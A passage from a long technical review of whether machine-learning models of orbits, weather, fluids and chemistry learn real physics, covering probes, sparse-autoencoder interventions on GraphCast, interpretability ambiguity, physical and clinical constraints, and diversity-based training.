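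To run that experiment on an orbit network, a researcher could increase the network's internal force by 0.5, in the units of Liu and colleagues, and leave everything else alone. The next position should move by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and the researcher could check whether the prediction moves by that amount in the right direction. Liu and colleagues report no interventions of this kind.

Such interventions sometimes confirm what a probe suggests. Other researchers altered an Othello network's internal record of the board, and the network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on oscillating systems. The researchers set four criteria for concluding that a network uses a particular method, two based on correlation and two on intervention. They found that the transformer's output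 depended on an internal version of the matrix exponential, the standard tool for calculating how such a system changes over time. A transformer can therefore learn a physicist's method from data, at least for a simple linear system.

### Later work on orbits

The closest follow-up kept the bins and the long context. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of about 109 million parameters on 100,000 orbits around stars of varying mass. During training, some versions also had to predict physical quantities such as the planet's angular momentum,

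L = μ·(x·v_y − y·v_x),

where x and y give its position relative to the star, v_x and v_y its velocity, and μ is a combination of the two masses. The researchers did not use this extra output when they generated orbits, but the versions trained with it still generated more accurate ones. Training had evidently changed how the network predicted positions, and shortening the context was unnecessary.

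The researchers supplied the correct values of L, so this is not a rediscovery of Newton's law. L would also stay constant under any force directed at the star, and its constancy is equivalent to Kepler's second law, that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To test what each version had learned about forces, Christou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 25 labelled points per orbit, much as in the test that the first transformer had failed. An extra training objective that linked each body's representation from one time step to the next improved what some versions learned about forces, including the direction of forces on orbits with a different shape or star. They warn that a better internal estimate of a physical quantity does not automatically make long rollouts more reliable, which is a further reason to test how a network uses the quantities it encodes.

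*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network in which Kepler's third law appears. The model was trained on simulated positions and velocities, without labels for physical quantities. The frequencies in its internal activity varied with the size of the orbit raised to the power −1.4991, very close to the −1.5 in Kepler's law. Because a planet's frequency is visible in its path, this result shows that the network represents the timing of the orbit correctly, but provides little evidence about whether it represents a force.

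Building more physics into a model makes Newton's law of gravity easier to recover. Lemos and colleagues, in an earlier study cited by Vafa and colleagues, recovered it from a network that already had Newton's laws of motion and a separate force between each pair of bodies built in. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts that success with the ordinary transformer's failure, and warns that imposing physics too rigidly can hide the effect astronomers hope to find.

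Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the inductive bias probe requires researchers to propose a state and know its value for every example. This is harder in real problems than in these simulations. Linear probes, similarly, find only the quantities researchers look for. Both methods are therefore better suited to checking whether a model has learned a known mechanism than to discovering an unknown one.

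Real data could be more informative in another respect. All three groups simulated planets that do not attract one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and a network could predict it just by continuing the ellipse. Real planets disturb each other's orbits. In the 1840s astronomers used Newton's law to calculate, from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, where another planet must be, and they found Neptune close to that position. A test on simulated planets that attract one another would distinguish a network that can only continue ellipses from one that can combine forces, and it would not require examining the internals of either network.

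## Looking inside weather and fluid models

The laws that govern the atmosphere are also well known, and conventional weather models solve them numerically. Neural weather models instead learn from ERA5, a record of past weather reconstructed from observations and a physical model, to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. They make longer forecasts by rollout, feeding each prediction back in as the next input, and now often beat conventional models on standard scores. To find out whether they have learned any physics, researchers test them on cases with known physical outcomes, and examine and alter their internal activity.

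### What forecast scores measure

A common score is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which can make it look poor at extremes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34 °C or 40 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37 °C, which always has a squared error of 9 but never predicts a record. A single physical simulation would give either 34 °C or 40 °C, so it would predict a record half the time, but its average squared error would be 18.

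In April 2026 Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported that neural models forecast record-breaking heat worse than HRES, a high-resolution physical simulation from the European weather centre. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this compares an average with a single possible outcome. They compared *ensembles* instead, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. The share of members that exceed the record gives a probability p, which the Brier score compares with what happened:

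(p − o)², where o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not.

In the example, where lower scores are better, an ensemble with half its members at 40 °C scores 0.25, while the 37 °C forecast and the single simulation both average 0.5.

Wessel and colleagues compared GenCast and FGN, two neural ensembles from Google DeepMind, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They compared the forecasts both as issued and after a standard statistical correction.

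| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the neural ensembles. Many of the misses before correction therefore came from a bias or a lack of spread that simple statistics can repair. The neural ensembles still had better Brier scores.

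The argument about averages does not fully explain the earlier result. On days that reach 40 °C, the 37 °C forecast still has a lower mean squared error than the random simulation (9 against 18). Yet HRES had a much lower error on record days than the average of the physics-based ensemble. It was also warmer than that average in over 80 per cent of record cases, whereas an independent simulation would be warmer about half the time. HRES may have benefited from coming from the same high-resolution system as the data Wessel and colleagues used to check the forecasts.

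Results for extremes depend heavily on the data used to check the forecasts. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 and the HRES data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some forecast times. They therefore also used data from 5,778 weather stations, where FGN improved the score for records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours. This is good evidence that the neural ensembles forecast record heat better than the physics-based ensemble in 2022, although it covers only one year and one variable.

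### Storms that are rare or absent in the training data

Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of the points in a global grid, so they barely affect a global average. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of 178 cyclones separately. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, FGN gave the observed position a higher probability density than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble came closer.

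Part of the weakness may come from ERA5, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. The developers had fine-tuned both networks on more detailed data, but the networks' storms were still closer in intensity to those in ERA5.

FGN and GenCast reproduced the link between a storm's wind and its central pressure. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training objective scored each variable separately and did not directly reward reproducing this relationship. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that a realistic relationship does not show which mechanism a network has learned.

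Good average accuracy can also hide failures in particular cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier neural model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall but did worse on rare sharp turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Removing strong storms from the training data tests extrapolation more directly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in 2025 with the network FourCastNet. The retrained network could not forecast the most intense cyclones, but the global score did not reveal this because the network forecast global weather about as well as before. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, so it could apply what it had learned about storms elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments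 because their own results do not rule out problems with extrapolation.

### Disturbances with known effects

Real storms resemble past storms, so a network might forecast them by matching patterns. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather situations unlike anything in its training data, for which theory and observation supply the expected response. They began with a seasonal average of the atmosphere, x̄, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network N would normally change this state to N(x̄) in one step. They subtracted that change at every step, so that only the disturbance would develop:

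x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here f is a steady outside influence, such as heating. If f is zero and x starts at x̄, the state never changes. They then ran four experiments.

In the first, they heated the air over the tropics by 0.1 °C a day. Over 20 days, waves spread from the heated region into both hemispheres, more strongly in the winter one, as in classical theory.

The second started with a dip in the pressure pattern over the western Pacific. It grew into a chain of storms that moved downstream, and small storms called polar lows formed behind it. The same disturbance in summer conditions produced much weaker storms.

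For the third, they lowered the pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere but left the wind unchanged. Real air would start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation would turn it until it circled the low. Pangu-Weather's wind blew inwards at about 5 m/s after one hour and almost circled the low after six. This timing is realistic, since the swing direction of a free pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn.

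The last experiment started with weak low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic. Only those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes. One of these deeper lows decayed instead when all the moisture was removed from the air. Condensing water vapour supplies a hurricane's energy, and the network had learned this connection although it does not explicitly calculate condensation.

Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevented it. Instead, the disturbance spread gradually, which is good evidence against crude pattern matching. But they chose the experiments themselves and judged the agreement mostly by its general form, without running a physical model on the same disturbances.

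The same approach can create storms that nobody has observed. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) found small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that made the storm in a neural model turn towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and reach a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Without observations to compare against, checking whether such a storm is physically possible would take a trusted physical simulation.

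### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers who want to know what a network computes usually start with its *neurons*, the individual numbers in its internal activity. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its meaning is hard to determine. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that describes the first network's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called *features*.

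MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this method to GraphCast, another Google DeepMind weather model. GraphCast represents the globe by 40,962 connected points and processes them in 16 layers. At each layer, every point has a list v of 512 numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Run GraphCast on 40 years of past weather and record the lists at one layer. MacMillan and Ouellette chose the eighth, which gave 2.39 billion lists.
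2. Convert each list into a larger set of feature activations and keep only the k highest, setting the rest to zero: α = TopK(W_enc(v − b)). Their main example had 4,096 features and k = 32.
3. Reconstruct the original list from those few activations: v̂ = W_dec·α + b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust W_enc, W_dec and b to make the reconstruction error ‖v − v̂‖ small, with an additional term that brings unused features back into use.
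5. Map where each feature is active and compare the maps with the weather.

Suppose a network has two neurons, both with the value 3. Read separately, they look like two active parts. If the autoencoder has learned a feature with direction (0.71, 0.71), it can describe the same activity as one feature with activation 4.24. A network with two neurons can have many more than two such directions, which is why the autoencoder has more features than the network has neurons.

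The first four steps use no information about what the features mean. Researchers name the features in the fifth step, so a name such as "cyclone feature" is at first based on a correlation.

### Cyclones, seasons and the computing grid

One feature was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. MacMillan and Ouellette scored its detections with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclones detected. The feature scored 0.48 out of 1, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. Single neurons did better on atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), reaching 0.30, which was competitive with the features. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure pattern holds up passing weather. GraphCast may represent blocking with many features together, or in another layer.

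Other features followed the daily cycle, the seasons, rainfall and desert heating. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not an input to GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast computes the ice extent from other variables, but they acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. A feature that responded to cold polar air might produce a similar map.

They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and seasonal cycles too, because the input weather data have them, so those cycles are not evidence that GraphCast learned anything. The trained network's features did look more like weather patterns, while the random network's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

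Some of the trained network's features were *grid-locked*, meaning they followed the pattern of GraphCast's computing grid instead of the weather. The grid comes from repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid. Points from the early divisions have long-distance connections that later points lack, so it makes sense for the network to process them differently.

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether the cyclone feature affected forecasts by multiplying its activation by 1 + γ at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5. They left unchanged the part of the activity that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Higher values of γ gave stronger winds and lower pressure, and lower values weakened the storm. Only the largest increase made the storm grow unrealistically.

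They also checked whether wind and pressure still fitted together. Around the eye of a hurricane, the two should approximately satisfy

g·∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v,

where v is the wind speed, r the distance from the eye, Z the height of a pressure surface, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye and a latitude of 25°, raising the wind from 50 to 60 m/s requires a slope in the pressure surface about 43 per cent steeper. An intervention that simply increased every field by 20 per cent would break this balance. For moderate changes to the feature, GraphCast's storms kept it. That makes it less likely that the feature merely paints stronger winds onto the map, though later layers may have repaired an unbalanced change, as MacMillan and Ouellette note.

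### Removing and amplifying features

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used the same autoencoder to test whether a feature needs a physical meaning to matter for the forecast. They rotated the weather around the globe to identify grid-locked features, which stay at the same grid points while features that describe the weather move with it.

Setting one grid-locked feature to zero raised the 48-hour error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 1.50 metres, or 19 per cent. Removing a feature fixed to land with similar coverage made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects, so this one was unusually important.

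GraphCast clearly depends on this feature, but that dependence is not necessarily a fault. The grid is the same in every forecast, so a calculation that relies on it will not break when the weather changes. Setting an always-active feature to zero also gives later layers an input that never occurred in training. Replacing the feature with its average value would help show how much of the damage came from that unfamiliar input.

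Gu and Last then studied seven tropical cyclones that intensified rapidly, a process GraphCast underestimates. They chose one feature associated with convection (rising moist air) and one with vorticity (spin) near the surface. They changed each feature's activation f to

f′ = f + (α − 1)·max(f − f_normal, 0),

where f_normal is its typical value at that place and season without a storm. Setting α = 0 removes the excess due to the storm, and α = 2 doubles it.

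Removing the excess activity weakened the predicted storms, shrinking the fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Removing it from control features that are active equally often across the globe changed the pressure fall by less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms these controls were only about 2 per cent as active as the convection features, so there was very little to remove. Two per cent of 2.5 hPa is 0.05 hPa, so the controls could have had the same effect per unit of activity. Random changes of equal size are a fairer comparison, but Gu and Last ran those only for a group of convection features.

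Amplifying the features reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51 per cent for convection and 42 per cent for vorticity. These figures use the best α for each storm, which a forecaster could not know in advance. Gu and Last therefore also chose α for each storm using the results from the other six. They compared this with ordinary bias correction, which adds the average error on the other six storms to the forecast pressure.

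| Method | Median pressure error with the best α for each storm (hPa) | Median pressure error with settings from the other storms (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified forecast | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Convection feature | 2.37 | 7.43 |
| Vorticity feature | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Bias correction | – | 2.28 |

The convection gain disappeared because the best setting varied widely between storms. For Typhoon Haishen, the value that suited the other storms raised the error from 4.87 to 12.88 hPa. The vorticity gain remained, and the feature did better than bias correction on three of the seven storms. The setting chosen for vorticity was always α = 3, the highest value tested, so a higher one might have worked better.

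The forecast made all seven storms too weak, so the test favours any method that deepens storms, including bias correction. It doesn't show whether either method would leave ordinary storms unchanged. Gu and Last also measured error against ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so a forecast that matches ERA5 can still badly underestimate the real storm.

The experiments show that these two directions in GraphCast's activity influence predicted intensity. They are weaker evidence that the directions represent convection and vorticity, because Gu and Last assigned those names by correlation, and a general "storm strength" feature could respond in the same way. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, instead used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most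 within a chosen region. They found directions associated with large midlatitude waves and with humidity, and some neurons contributed strongly to both. These findings are preliminary and also rest on correlation.

### A fluid model with no clear match to physics

The results were less clear for Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter network that the research group Polymathic AI trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, examined how Walrus represents shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form whirls. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on one of the network's middle layers.

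To decide which features to examine, they compared each feature's total activity over time with the flow's *enstrophy*,

ℰ = ∫ |ω|² dx,

where ω is the local rate of spin. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. When they shuffled the enstrophy values among the time steps, only 1 per cent of correlations exceeded 0.30.

About 225 of the 22,528 features would meet that standard by chance. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald report that about 10 per cent did, or some 2,250, although a caption in the paper gives 6 per cent. They conclude that correlation with enstrophy does not identify the features that matter. So many features probably passed because enstrophy tends to fall as these flows lose energy. Any feature whose activity also declines during the simulation will correlate with it, whatever the feature represents. Shuffling the time steps removes this shared trend, so the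 resulting threshold is too low. A fairer test would remove the trend from both the features and enstrophy before comparing them.

Maps of the features were also hard to interpret. Early in two of the simulations, the same features were active in similar parts of the flow, such as the channels between whirls. Later the similarity disappeared, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next. No stable set of features corresponded to the quantities physicists use to describe such flows.

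Rosenfeld and Sonnewald do not conclude that Walrus lacks physics, because the autoencoder covered only one layer and the relevant information could be elsewhere or spread over many features. They also did not alter any features, so there is no causal evidence of the kind available for GraphCast. They did find a definite fault in Walrus's outputs by comparing how energy was distributed across scales, without using the autoencoder. Walrus's one-step predictions looked almost perfect, but in the simulation they chose as a reference, it produced too much fine structure and too little at intermediate scales.

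### Several explanations for one network

Interpretability can be underspecified in much the same way as prediction, because more than one explanation of a network's internals may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several *circuits* (subsets of the network's parts) could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed the causal tests that researchers use to confirm an explanation.

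*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two causes of this ambiguity. One is that several explanations fit the same observations, as the four valve formulas did. The other is *overdetermination*, in which a network has several parts that can each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose that parts A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Each part still gives every output correctly when the other is switched off. "A does it" and "B does it" are equally accurate and equally simple, so neither more recordings of the network's normal operation nor a preference for simpler explanations would help choose between them.

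A more specific intervention shows which explanation is correct. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, leaving the explanation that includes both parts. Overdetermination therefore requires more informative interventions, whereas limiting which kinds of explanation are acceptable reduces the first kind of ambiguity.

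The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity in its brain related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without allowing for chance. According to the paper, interpretability methods have a similar problem, since several, including sparse autoencoders, can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

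The paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised versions of the network. If T measures how well the explanation fits, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. MacMillan and Ouellette's comparison with a single random GraphCast helped find misleading features, but one random network cannot give a p-value below ½.

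This control can change a conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, the language model that D'Amour and colleagues retrained. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Random layers evidently preserve much of the information in the words. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, those on the middle layers still did better than those on the randomised copies.

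*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a low standard and does not make an explanation unique. The paper therefore also asks researchers to state which behaviour they are explaining, how large the remaining error is, and how much the explanation changes with the data, the seed and the method. If several explanations remain, researchers should report them all, much as Beven advises hydrologists to keep every acceptable model of a river.

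Some researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that better tools will find it. The paper replies that even then the evidence has to single that algorithm out. In practice, the ambiguity matters only when the remaining explanations disagree about something the user needs to know. If every acceptable account of GraphCast predicted that strengthening a certain direction deepens storms, a forecaster could rely on that prediction without choosing between them. An auditor who wants to know whether the storm will deepen for the right physical reason needs more, including evidence from outside the network, because explaining a model does not by itself explain the world. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) also stress this point in *From Observation to Insight*.

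The GraphCast and Walrus studies each examined one trained network, so they do not show whether a retrained, equally accurate version would have the same features. FGN is convenient for testing this because it combines four independently trained networks. Researchers could train an autoencoder on each, look for matching cyclone features, and check whether amplifying them has the same effect on the same storms.

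## Training methods and data that narrow the choice of model

A developer who wants to change which model a training pipeline returns has to add information that the original training data lack, either from existing knowledge of the system or from new measurements. A developer who has neither can keep several models and report where they disagree. Studying a trained model, for example to find out how the weather model GraphCast represents a cyclone, does not change which model the pipeline returns.

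### Rules built into a model

The models that fit the valve data are those with a + b = 1. An engineer who knows that opening a valve never reduces the flow can also require that neither a nor b be negative. This *monotonicity* constraint rules out (3, −2) but leaves (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). An engineer who believes that the two pipes are identical can add a *symmetry* constraint, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the valve positions are swapped. Only (½, ½) fits the data and satisfies this constraint, but it is wrong because the second pipe has a blockage. Its held-out error is still zero, so the test does not reveal the mistake.

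Imposing a symmetry on a model is safest when the symmetry comes from well-tested physics. The energy of an isolated molecule does not depend on its orientation, and a potential that takes only the distances between atoms as input satisfies this automatically. In other fields, the right symmetry depends on the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that training on rotated photographs may help a model identify flowers but not traffic signs.

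A *conservation* constraint keeps a total fixed, such as the number of nitrogen atoms in a sealed box. The simplest way to encourage this is a penalty. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) tried one on a network for climate models, with the loss

(1 − α)·MSE + α·P,

where MSE is the mean squared prediction error, P is the mean squared violation of the conservation laws, and α sets the balance between them. The developer has to trade one against the other.

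Building the conservation laws into the architecture avoids this trade-off. In the convection network, the laws amount to four linear equations linking 304 inputs and 218 outputs. A network can predict 214 of the outputs and calculate the other four from the equations. A network built this way conserved mass, energy and radiation to within rounding error and predicted about as well as the unconstrained network.

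A similar design works in chemistry. If a reaction only converts NO into NO₂ or back, a network that predicts the two rates of change separately can create nitrogen by mistake. Predicting one rate r and setting the changes to −r and +r prevents this. *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) generalises the approach with a table S of how many atoms of each element each molecule contains, and allows only rates of change ċ for which S·ċ = 0. On 200 new simulations of a five-species system, this design's conservation error was 104 times smaller than that of a network trained with a penalty, and nearly 10,000 times smaller than that of an unconstrained network.

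Developers can also correct the predictions of a trained network. If it predicts changes of −5 and +6 units of nitrogen in two species, the total rises by one unit, which violates conservation of nitrogen. A correction weighted by uncertainty changes the less reliable prediction more. If the second prediction has four times the error variance of the first, the corrected values are −5.2 and +5.2. *A nudge to the truth* (2024) applied this kind of correction to an earlier network for air chemistry. The correction had only a minor effect on accuracy for the key species, although it raised the R² for NO₂ to 0.95, the same as for a network with built-in conservation.

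A conservation rule is correct only if the model tracks every species that can gain or lose the conserved element. The chemical model behind that network did not track water, so reactions could move hydrogen out of the tracked species. Forcing the tracked hydrogen to balance would have introduced an error, so the researchers conserved only carbon and nitrogen.

### Why conservation often fails to bring stability

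Constraints have a mixed record in atmospheric models. In the white paper *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) write that physical constraints have "not consistently improved accuracy or stability" even in networks for single components. They give no figures, but cite a 2022 study of a neural chemistry solver, led by Kelp, and a 2023 study of how air carries organic aerosol, led by Sturm. Both co-wrote the white paper, so this is partly a judgement on their own work.

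In the NO example, the design with −r and +r conserves nitrogen whatever the value of r, even if r is ten times too large or has the wrong sign. A network that moves the mixture 10 per cent further from chemical balance at every step will become unstable even if it conserves every atom. An early random-forest emulator of atmospheric chemistry conserved the atoms of the nitrogen oxides, but its errors still grew exponentially in simulations longer than a few weeks.

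In some of these models, better training data have done more to improve stability. Kelp, Jacob and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network chemical solver while a global simulation was running, instead of on a stored dataset (*An Online-Learned Neural Network Chemical Solver for Stable Long-Term Global Simulations*). This made the solver more accurate and stable, according to Eos' *Accurate and Fast Emulation with Online Machine Learning*.

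*Emulating thousands of near-explicit chemical species with an actively trained neural operator* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a network that predicts 4,691 chemical species. In 14 six-hour test rollouts, one version trained on one-hour simulations diverged 13 times and another diverged all 14 times. After further training on six-hour simulations, neither version diverged in any rollout. In the six cases within the normal range of conditions, the final error of the more accurate version fell by 88 per cent, and its error in the total amounts of the chemical elements fell by 98 per cent. Both stability and conservation therefore improved, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of longer simulations from that of more training.

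Constraints make simulations more stable when they prevent the error that causes the failure. The rule against negative amounts of water kept the ICON simulations from crashing within days, and conservative, smooth forces stopped simulated materials from gaining energy. Lastrucci, Gromotka and colleagues (2025), in *Picard-KKT-hPINN*, found that enforcing conservation laws in a chemical engineering model can also improve accuracy when data are scarce.

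For large Earth-science models, Kelp, Arzani and colleagues prefer checking outputs against physical laws after training to imposing those laws during training. They argue that the known laws cover only part of the system, and that imposing them may stop a network from learning something unexpected. They cite the orbit study by Vafa and colleagues as evidence of this risk, but the transformer in that study had no physical constraints, so the study does not show that constraints do harm. Checking after training can reject a bad model, but it does not make the pipeline more likely to produce a good one.

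### Clinicians' expectations as constraints

Experts can often say which way an effect should go even if they have no equation for it. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used such knowledge in a model that predicts whether a man treated for prostate cancer will be alive ten years later. The study had records of 85,432 American patients, with 23 features each.

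Five clinicians judged how an increase in each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. Their majority answers and a discussion with one clinician were used to choose nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of a blood marker called PSA, and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

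The model combines many *decision trees*, which sort patients by questions such as whether PSA exceeds a certain level. The constraints allow a tree to split patients on one of the nine features only if patients with higher values of that feature do not get a higher predicted chance of survival.

To see what each model had learned, the researchers gave every test patient the same value of one feature, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. Although the unconstrained model was trained on 68,345 patients, its predicted survival sometimes rose with a more advanced tumour or a higher PSA, even at values that were common in the data. The constraints removed these reversals without changing the AUC, which was 0.77.

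Vallon and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy for samples of 100 and 200 patients and made no clear difference for larger ones. When the researchers reversed the constraints, so that older age or a more advanced cancer could never lower predicted survival, the model did significantly worse at every sample size.

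The data were therefore enough to reject the opposite of the clinicians' view, but not to choose between a model that follows this view everywhere and one that departs from it in places. That choice has to be based on the clinicians' knowledge, and here constraining the model to follow their view did not reduce accuracy. Both models were tested on patients from the same database, so the study does not show that the constrained model would do better elsewhere.

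A monotonicity constraint can fail to fit the data even when the medical reasoning behind it is right. For example, if doctors follow up patients with a high PSA more closely and catch other illnesses earlier, those patients might live longer than similar patients with a lower PSA. A model constrained so that predicted survival never rises with PSA would then underestimate their survival.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model. Six clinicians saw charts of the features that most affected each model's prediction for a patient, and chose the prediction they thought was better. Across 216 patients, they chose the constrained model 47.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more, which Vallon and colleagues take as early evidence that such feedback could guide training.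 In this study, though, asking clinicians for general rules worked much better than asking them to judge individual explanations.

### Training models to be different

Experts can write constraints only for faults they have thought of. Another approach is to search for several different ways of fitting the data and then choose among them. Retraining with new random seeds may not find these alternatives, because networks tend to learn the easiest feature that fits the data.

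In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land, so a network could learn either the bird or the background. The test included all four combinations of bird and background, and the score was the accuracy on the worst of them. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8 per cent. Using a few labelled test photographs to choose between the two networks raised the score only to 36.0 per cent, which suggests that both relied on the background.

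Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad force models apart by comparing their *input gradients*. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes with each input. For each pair of models, they add to the loss a multiple of

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) = (∇f₁·∇f₂)² / (|∇f₁|²·|∇f₂|²),

which is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The gradient of a valve formula is (a, b). The penalty is ½ for the pair (1, 0) and (½, ½), and 0 for the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), so training could return a model for each valve. But it is also 0 for (3, −2) and (0.4, 0.6), which both fit the data and are both wrong.

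An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy this penalty by responding to a few isolated ones, which makes no difference on real photographs. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty,

‖proj(∇f) − ∇f‖²,

where proj keeps only the directions in which real images vary. They learn these directions from unlabelled images, ideally from the conditions in which people will use the model. The valve records would be no help for this, because they vary in only one direction. The engineer would need records of the valves in different positions, although not the flows that resulted.

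They tested the method on images made of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. During training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label, but in each test only one was informative. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to use only the digit, and did no better than chance when the informative picture was the house number or the vehicle. When eight models were trained with both penalties, then refined and combined, the best model for each test averaged 85.4 per cent across the four tests. Models trained directly for each test averaged 85.5 per cent. With the gradient penalty alone, the average was only 71.9 per cent, even with 1,024 models.

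On the tumour images of Camelyon17, the best of 12 models trained with the gradient penalty scored 82.5 per cent at the new hospital, against 68.4 per cent for ordinary training. A developer would get that result only by picking the best model. Some of the 12 scored below the ordinary model, and held-out accuracy did not help to identify the better ones. Labels for 1 per cent of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to choose between them, because accuracy on those images had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on all of them.

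Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, compares the models' answers on unlabelled examples from the new conditions. It penalises the *mutual information* between two models' answers y₁ and y₂,

I = Σ p(y₁, y₂)·ln[ p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁)·p(y₂)) ],

where the sum covers every combination of answers. This is zero when one model's answer gives no information about the other's. If each model says yes half the time and they always agree, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always disagree, since a model that reverses every answer of another relies on the same feature.

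The developer then labels the examples on which the models disagree most and keeps the model that gets the most right. In the bird test, DivDis scored 82.4 per cent with two models and 16 labels. An expert who knows which part of each image should matter can sometimes choose without new labels, by checking which part each model relies on.

### When diversity does not help

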